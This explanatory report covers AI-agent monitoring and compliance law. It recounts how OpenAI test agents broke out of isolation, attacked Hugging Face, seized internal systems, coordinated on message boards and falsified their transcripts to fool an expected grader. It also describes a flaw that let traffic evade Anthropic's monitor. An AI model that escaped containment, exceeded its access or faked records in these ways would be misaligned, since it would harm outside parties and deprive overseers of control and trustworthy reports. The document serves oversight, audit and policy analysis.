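OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual use of credentials inside its own research systems, which the agents were taking over at the time. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI's published timeline lists no alert about the break-in itself. These dates fit iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

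Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. In the 27 June incident, detection took only about a day, but the agents kept their administrator rights for eight more days because of what people decided after the alert, so a faster monitor would not have helped. Between 8 and 19 July, the agents used the internet for 11 days without causing any alert that OpenAI has reported, so better detection could have made a difference.

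The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the speed of the agents. The alert came at 12:03, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords, keys and similar secrets, and took control of a machine running the package store.

### What OpenAI added afterwards

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the chain-of-thought monitors the company runs on its internal coding agents did not cover the tests in the incident. OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all tool use by its more powerful Astra models.

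OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

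On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule requires a pause after a severe alert about real activity, even if nobody yet understands how serious it is. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July and staff had received the page immediately, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the rule only helps if someone classes the alert as severe, and the staff who saw the activity on 27 June might not have done so.

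OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made the claim. For its review of old records, it tuned a monitor to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, and such a monitor will do well on that incident. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the claim, so readers can't tell how many other pages the staff would have received that week.

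In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, which checks coding agents' riskier actions before they happen, on records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Customers' agents could have had this protection while OpenAI's own research agents did not. The bank would make an equivalent mistake if it monitored the agents that serve applicants but not a test copy with access to the same network.

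### Records the agents had falsified

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, Redwood and METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities), to study the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

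The investigators found that many agents wanted to falsify their own records. These agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained false entries that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out larger ones, because more sophisticated falsifications would be harder to find.

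OpenAI, however, states in its technical report that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two findings may concern different records, since OpenAI was discussing behaviour in training and the investigators studied the ExploitGym runs. But a monitor that relied on the transcripts the investigators received would have had some false evidence.

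The agents took much less care to hide their reasoning. They wrote explicitly about their attempts at deception, and the investigators saw no interest in manipulating the chain of thought. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the agents' reasoning, so the agents had no reason to expect a grader to read it. If this guess is right, the rule that OpenAI's scan found broken in other models helped make it possible to reconstruct this incident. A company that lets graders read the reasoning may lose its best evidence about later failures.

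The investigators also had to use AI models, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts, because there were too many long ones for three people to read. One automated search for falsified records missed the falsifications by the agent that had founded the message board. The investigators found those falsifications by other means.

### The cases compared

The incidents at OpenAI between May and July were connected, but different people or systems noticed each stage:

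| Case | Control that failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Response, or checks proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading of reasoning at OpenAI | Graders must not see the reasoning | OpenAI's automated scan | Found after the models' release | The scan can now check new training runs |
| Grading of reasoning at Anthropic (8% of episodes) | The same | Anthropic | Found after it had affected three models | Redwood proposes sampling and automated tests of graders |
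| First message board and internet access, May | Isolation of agents from each other and the internet | An OpenAI team | About two weeks after the first message | No escalation to incident leaders |
| Takeover of the package store, June | Limits on agents' access rights | A security tool | About one day, then eight more before staff shut down the store | Tighter restrictions and a rebuilt store |
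| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Isolation, again | Hugging Face | Two days for Hugging Face to cut access; nine for OpenAI to make the connection | Monitoring of reasoning in tests; a 30-minute limit for deciding whether to pause |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, July | Limits on access to internal systems | A security tool | Alert on the day of the takeover; five and a half hours until staff began stopping the tests | Wider security monitoring; tools to stop tests quickly |

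OpenAI introduced the measures in the last two rows as a single programme after the July incidents.

### Which failures a check of settings could have caught

Some of these failures needed no judgement to detect, such as a grader's input containing the model's reasoning or a test running without its usual monitor. Comparing the list of running tests with the list of monitored ones would have revealed the missing monitor. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on purpose, so the useful alert would have been for a test that had fewer safeguards and also lacked a monitor.

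In a third example, agents created two administrator accounts on 26 June, and staff discovered the compromise on 5 July. By 20 July, responders had removed 22 agent-created accounts. A program that checks each new administrator against a list of approvals could have flagged the first account within minutes, without analyzing why the agent created it. This would work much like the bank's comparison of opened accounts with passed identity checks.

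Isolation is harder to check. The settings meant to keep the agents off the internet were in place, but the agents got around them through flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about. A check of the settings would have found nothing wrong. A test program that tried to open a web page from inside the sandbox would have found the connection blocked, because it would not have used those flaws.

A rule based on where the agent connected, whatever method it used, could have done better. If software at the edge of the network recorded every outgoing connection, a monitor could flag any address not on an approved list. OpenAI now limits outgoing traffic to approved destinations and is adding several independent checks for attempts to get around the limit. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack the boundaries regularly, which should find some flaws that a simple test program would miss.

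Other parts of the incident did require judgement about conduct. Searching a network for weak points looks like an attack, but it is also what an agent is supposed to do in a hacking test. This may be why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, though OpenAI does not give their reasons. Messages between agents are equally ambiguous, because OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and gives them a tool for it. OpenAI also says it sometimes wants an agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

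To decide such cases, a monitor needs to know what the agent's task allowed and what it was trying to achieve. An AI judge with access to the agents' reasoning would have found this case unusually easy. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped over similar doubts, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A rule-based check that looked only for the word "authorization" before a risky action might have accepted this. The judge, or the software that supplies its input, has to know who can give permission.

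The judge could have read only a random sample of the transcripts. The investigators write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were 4% of the total, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that size would have been less likely to include one in the first hours, when only about 50 agents had found the board. By the time hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, almost any regular review of transcripts could have caught the attack.

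### What published cases leave out

All these cases became public because somebody noticed a failure and chose to publish it. Before OpenAI ran its scan, for instance, Redwood criticised Anthropic for grading reasoning and praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding this error. Redwood could infer little from the absence of reports, because OpenAI itself did not yet know that it had made the same error.

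Companies also influence what outsiders can find out. OpenAI chose the dates that the METR and Redwood investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the May message board and the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, which matter most for judging a monitor. The claim that better monitoring would have caught the attack a day early therefore depends on OpenAI's account.

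OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

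The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These cases show that the Hugging Face incident was not a freak event, but they can't show what share of failures the companies' monitors catch, because nobody knows how many failures occur.

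A count of published failures can even make the better monitor look worse. Suppose one company has 100 failures in a year, detects 60 and publishes 30, while another has 200, detects 20 and publishes all 20. The first company's monitor detects 60% of failures and the second's only 10%, yet the first company appears to have had more failures. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. This would improve the accounts of known failures, but only seeded tests or searches by outsiders could reveal how many go unnoticed.

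One such search found AI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board, according to a report by outside researchers that Fortune (2026) covered in September. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. After the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI learned of another failure to contain its agents and apparently did not make it public.

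## What does the law require, and can outsiders rely on a company's own monitor?

Whether a company must look for and report failures like these depends on which law applies to it. The EU's AI Act and the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely heavily on companies to check themselves. None of these laws requires an AI judge or any other particular kind of monitor. The EU Act contains the clearest duty to keep monitoring a system in use, but that duty does not apply until December 2027.

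### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The Act places most of its monitoring duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Five articles matter most for monitoring:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Is continuous monitoring required? |
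|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life | The process must be continuous, but regular reviews can be enough. |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Only the recording must be automatic. Nobody has to check the log as it grows. |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | A person must be able to monitor the system. Software can help that person. |
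| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system as its instructions describe, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it presents a risk | Yes, but the deployer has some choice of method. |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Yes, but the provider chooses the method. |

Article 72 comes closest to requiring compliance monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must collect data that allows it to evaluate its system's "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs and human oversight. The provider therefore has to find out whether these safeguards still work after it has sold the system.

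Article 72 of the Act requires monitoring to be proportionate to the system's risks, but it sets no deadline for detecting problems, whereas the EU's trading rules set one of five seconds. A provider could have an AI judge read every record within seconds, or it could analyse a sample once a month and argue that this was proportionate. *Recital 155*, which explains the article's purpose, mentions only corrective action "in a timely manner". Under the recital, providers should also analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems, which could include an AI judge that shares a blind spot with the agents it checks.

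These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing companies, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. If it takes all that time, providers of stand-alone systems will have three months to apply the guidance before their duties start. The original Act called for binding rules on the template by February 2026.

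The invented bank's agents might fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it doesn't mention opening an ordinary account. If the agents also decided which applicants could have an overdraft, the duties would probably apply. As a provider, the bank could then build the monitoring into the systems it already runs under financial law, as long as those systems gave equivalent protection.

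### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

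SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide much of what it promises. A company that promises to monitor all its internal agents has to do so, but a promise to "consider" monitoring requires almost nothing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the fine can reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

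New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state requires a company to check its AI agents continuously, though a company could use a continuous monitor to find the incidents it has to report.

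According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the bill's rules on safety frameworks. This means somebody outside the company has to examine the evidence, although the audit is annual rather than continuous.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could use continuous monitoring as one of its internal controls, and the external auditor would then have to decide how much to trust that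 monitoring.

### Laws that wait until AI can do the compliance work

Lawmakers may hesitate to require more monitoring because of its cost. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI itself will reduce this cost. They expect AI agents to test other AI systems, monitor them for incidents, write the reports that regulators require and track changes in the law, which would make a given level of safety cheaper over time. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, and they present the idea as a possible compromise.

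The compromise is an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Companies would avoid high costs until then, and supporters of regulation would already have a law passed. Existing laws often limit costs by exempting companies that train smaller models, whereas a trigger would limit costs for every company the law covers. Software firms would also know that a market for compliance tools was coming.

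O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate the trigger with an invented law on exporting the weights of dangerous AI models without permission. The law would cover a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing and it made someone without advanced training much better at engineering a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool met four conditions:

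- The tool can determine whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly includes no more than 1% of the models outside the law, and wrongly clears no more than 1% of those the law covers.
- Every affected company can buy it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model evaluated.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily understand and review.

All the numbers are placeholders for lawmakers to change. The 1% limits would be hard to verify. To show that a tool wrongly clears fewer than 1% of dangerous models, with the same confidence as in the earlier examples, testers would need to run it on about 370 models known to be dangerous and find no mistakes. If only 20 such models existed, a perfect result would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 17%. The Secretary would have to rely on artificial test cases, which may differ from real dangerous models.

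The limits would also work badly for monitoring everyday events. Suppose a law required banks to monitor their agents as soon as a monitor with 1% error rates was on sale. Because violations are rare at the invented bank, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false, and employees would have to review them all. Such a law would have to take effect only when both the price of the tool and the cost of reviewing its alerts were below set limits.

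O'Keefe and Frazier identify several problems with their proposal in Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* Lawmakers would have to define and measure how much work AI saves, which the two expect to be difficult. Someone could misuse the tool in their example as a training signal to build a model that is good at engineering pathogens. They also admit that their sample text doesn't force the Secretary to make the finding, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay the law for years. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a date on which the law takes effect anyway.

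Their most serious caveat is that dangerous abilities may arrive before reliable compliance tools. They reply that an AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk, at least where the risk grows with general ability. The break-in at Hugging Face casts some doubt on this. OpenAI's agents could already attack another company, but the outside investigators found AI models unreliable at reading the agents' transcripts. A trigger that required AI models to read transcripts reliably would have left the agents unregulated at that point.

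### How far could costs fall?

Ohm (2025) goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero*. He predicts that AI will push the cost of compliance "so close to zero" that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. In his view, compliance work is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, and AI models can already summarise laws, analyse data and write reports. He reviews the duties in the EU AI Act and concludes that AI can do each at least in part. Small companies could buy the same cheap services as large ones, so regulation would no longer favour large companies.

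The claim is narrow because Ohm defines the compliance burden as paperwork, including complex work that has so far needed human judgement, and excludes the cost of changing what a company does or how it designs its systems. If a law banned facial recognition, for example, the police would still have to pay for other ways of investigating crimes. He also accepts that AI can't fully automate duties that require people to work together, such as a board's review or a public consultation, and that compliance with unclear rules will be hard to automate.

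O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger. AI software can't guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory waiting period, and some tests of AI systems depend on people trying to make the systems misbehave. They also object that a forecast of low costs doesn't help lawmakers decide what to do while costs are still high.

Neither paper measures how much AI has saved any company. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. If that figure is right, automating all of these tasks would save the average firm little. The savings could be much larger for banks. O'Keefe and Frazier also cite an estimate that fighting financial crime costs companies in the US and Canada $61 billion a year, though this comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products.

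At the hypothetical bank, AI could cheaply write the monthly report on the identity check, but employees still have to approve the high-risk clients and review the AI judge's alerts. These are the parts of compliance that protect people, and the bank could cut their cost to zero only by removing the employees who do them.

Ohm answers those who doubt AI's abilities by arguing that if AI makes too many errors to do simple compliance work, society has even more reason to regulate it. He may be right, but the regulation would then be expensive to follow, and that expense is the objection he hoped to remove.

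### When a passing result counts as legal evidence

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that regulators approve certain compliance tools and favour companies that use them properly. A regulator could inspect these companies less often and, in an enforcement case, presume that a company had obeyed the law while using the tool unless someone proved otherwise. A law could also make proper use of the tool conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would protect the company from negligence suits. Similarly, the EU AI Act already lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models use an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

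Under the proposal, a company would lose its protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it. The tool should resist manipulation, and regulators should be confident that it achieves the intended results in real use. O'Keefe and Frazier also want several competing suppliers, so that none can charge too much.

Competition between suppliers could lower standards, because a company that can choose between approved tools has a reason to buy the one that finds the fewest violations. Regulators would therefore have to test each tool's detection rate themselves, and test it again whenever the supplier changed the tool's underlying model.

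Even a good tool leaves many choices to the company. If the invented bank changed its policy so that its agents rated 1% of applicants as high-risk instead of 2%, another 100 clients a day would open accounts without human approval. The dashboard would still show that an employee had approved every high-risk client. The bank could also raise the score at which its AI judge sends an alert, or leave a chat channel out of the log. Each change would weaken protection without making the dashboard look worse.

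A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of companies break a rule, and an approved tool passes 99% of those that obey it and only 1% of those that break it (all illustrative). After a pass, the chance that a company is breaking the rule falls from 10% to about 0.1%. Now suppose half of the offenders can choose their rules, thresholds or logs so that the tool always passes them. The chance after a pass is then

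(0.1 × 0.505) ÷ (0.1 × 0.505 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 5.4%.

The result still tells a regulator something, but the risk is about 50 times what the tool's test results suggest.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of automated controls giving a false picture of compliance. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in the cars recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. The tests measured emissions accurately, but in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road with their own equipment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

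A company's evidence about its controls can also be inaccurate without any deception. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report one of the flaws he found. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. A report based only on the traffic the software had classified as agent activity could have shown high coverage and missed the problem. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

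The right to challenge a presumption of compliance is useful only if outsiders can get the evidence to do so. If the bank's monitor passed a message that leaked an applicant's passport number, the applicant would have to prove that the monitor was wrong, but the bank would hold the logs. Treating monitoring as conclusive evidence of reasonable care would be worse, because the applicant would lose a negligence case even with proof that the monitor had missed the leak. A safer law would presume compliance only for companies that let a regulator test the monitor and examine records the company can't change.

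The weight a monitor's result deserves also depends on the rule. A supervisor can recheck compliance with the identity rule by comparing the list of opened accounts with the identity-check service's own log. If the two match, the supervisor hardly needs to trust the bank's monitor. An AI judge's verdict that no message contained personal data is much weaker evidence, because another judge, or the same judge after an update, might give a different verdict. Such a verdict could justify fewer inspections, but it shouldn't settle a dispute about a particular message.

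### What companies have promised about audits

A company can commit to outside checks before any law requires them. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The companies could improve a lot by learning from each other, since one that copied the best commitment on each criterion from any of the 12 would score 54%.

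Eight of the companies scored as follows on audits:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit or review |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA also scored 0% on internal audit. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, scored highest on external audit because it promised a yearly external check that it was following its framework.

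Anthropic scored 75%, but the roughly annual third-party review it promised covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had tested a safeguard on schedule without checking whether the safeguard worked. OpenAI promised outside tests of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole.

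Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with 43%, on checking that safeguards remain effective, while six of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. All 12 scored 0% on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and an outside review is less useful if the company can suppress the result.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. A company could audit itself carefully without mentioning it, or promise an audit and never hold one. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they didn't assess the quality of the commitments they found. Companies also revise their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the study can't show what every company promises now.

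### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, explain how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. At the invented bank, a compliance reviewer could confirm that an employee had approved every high-risk client. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the definition of "high-risk" was right, and whether an approval that took three seconds offered any protection.

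No single type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and of handling confidential information, but know little about the most advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the technology well, but Homewood and colleagues found that none had done a compliance review. They suggest using both types of firm together, though a company would then need more contracts and it might be unclear who was responsible for the verdict.

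Independent reviews also vary in depth. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, the company announces that a review took place, and failing the review does not delay any of the company's actions. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and examine the monitoring systems and code. They check each commitment against a detailed list of controls and publish a summary. The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only a review that examines the technical systems could have found a fault like the one METR found at Anthropic. A buyer or regulator who learns that a company "passed an independent review" needs to know which version it was.

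Reviewers can miss real problems or report false ones. A reviewer has a reason to be lenient if it depends on a large client for income or also sells that client consulting or model tests. Employees may hide problems because they fear retaliation or would gain from a model's release. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, whistleblower protection, and reviewers who sell the company nothing else. They also note research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

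Vague promises are harder to fix. If a framework commits a company to seek expert advice "as appropriate", almost any conduct complies, and a review becomes a formality. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace such phrases with rules under which a specific event always triggers a specific action. For example, the bank's policy could state that agents stop sending outside messages whenever the AI judge misses three seeded tests in a row, and a reviewer could check the records to see whether they had stopped.

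Timing is another weakness. Even the most demanding version happens only once a year, so the monitor could fail unnoticed for most of that time. An annual reviewer should therefore check how the monitor performed throughout the year. One way is to have an outsider plant test violations at random times and hide the list from the bank's staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators about the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its employees. Charnock and colleagues argue that it is well suited to evaluating risks from a company's internal use of AI, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet can't see which permissions the agents have or which of their actions the monitor reads. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site this way.

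AI companies have little experience with outside assessments of their monitoring so far. The first was METR's three-week assessment at Anthropic, in which one person examined part of the monitoring system. The second was a six-day investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, whose investigators could not question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. The Anthropic assessment found real vulnerabilities, which suggests that the method works. But neither assessment measured how much of the company's overall agent activity the monitors covered, or what share of violations they detected.

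Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised to do so on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents:** whether the monitors cover the actions that matter and reliably flag harmful ones, and whether staff follow up on alerts.
- **Security controls and permissions:** what restrictions the company places on its agents, and whether the agents can get around them.
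- **Alignment of the models:** whether the models deceive people or exploit flaws in their tests, at any stage from training to use.

Under one proposal, evaluators would work in the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not a finding that embarrasses it, and the evaluators would state whether a removal affected their conclusions. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any request for information. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

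Companies have reasons to resist on-site evaluators, who may overhear trade secrets and whose notes can become evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues mention, for example, that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Only companies that volunteer take on these risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting evaluators to company computers and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. In the US, some senior bank examiners can't accept paid work from banks they have supervised for one year.

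One proposed safeguard for companies, a contractual right to withdraw before the evaluators publish, would make the results less useful to outsiders. Suppose evaluators assess ten companies and find serious problems at four, and three of those four withdraw. The public then sees seven reports, only one of which describes a serious problem, so 14% of companies appear to have serious problems when the evaluators found them at 40%. If companies have this right, the evaluators should at least be able to announce that an assessment began and ended without a report.

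A voluntary arrangement also makes evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some of their drafting. Continuous access could increase this pressure, because the evaluators would have more to lose and would come to know the staff they were assessing. A legal right of access would reduce it. Illinois's law partly addresses the problem by making the audit compulsory, but a company that chooses its auditor can still choose a lenient one.

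### What companies could disclose

Most outsiders will never enter the company, so they depend on what it publishes. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require reports on internal use without specifying exactly what information they should contain. They propose four categories:

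| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models differ from the public ones, and how they score on tests of AI research |
| Use | Which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Which monitors are in place, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool them |
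| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, which behaviour the company monitors, and how it plans to respond |

Disclosure could show competitors how a company works and show attackers, or the models themselves, how to avoid a monitor. The paper proposes publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements.

Outsiders may not be able to judge a monitor from a general summary, since a company can truthfully say "we monitor our agents' outputs" whether the monitor reads 99% of them or 9%. They could learn more from a few numbers that would be of little use to an attacker: the share of agent activity the monitor covers, its detection rate on seeded tests, its false-alarm rate, and how long staff take to respond to an alert. Outsiders also need to know who measured each number and how. A 95% detection rate is much weaker evidence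 if the team that built the monitor also wrote the test cases than if an outsider wrote them and the team didn't know when they would appear.
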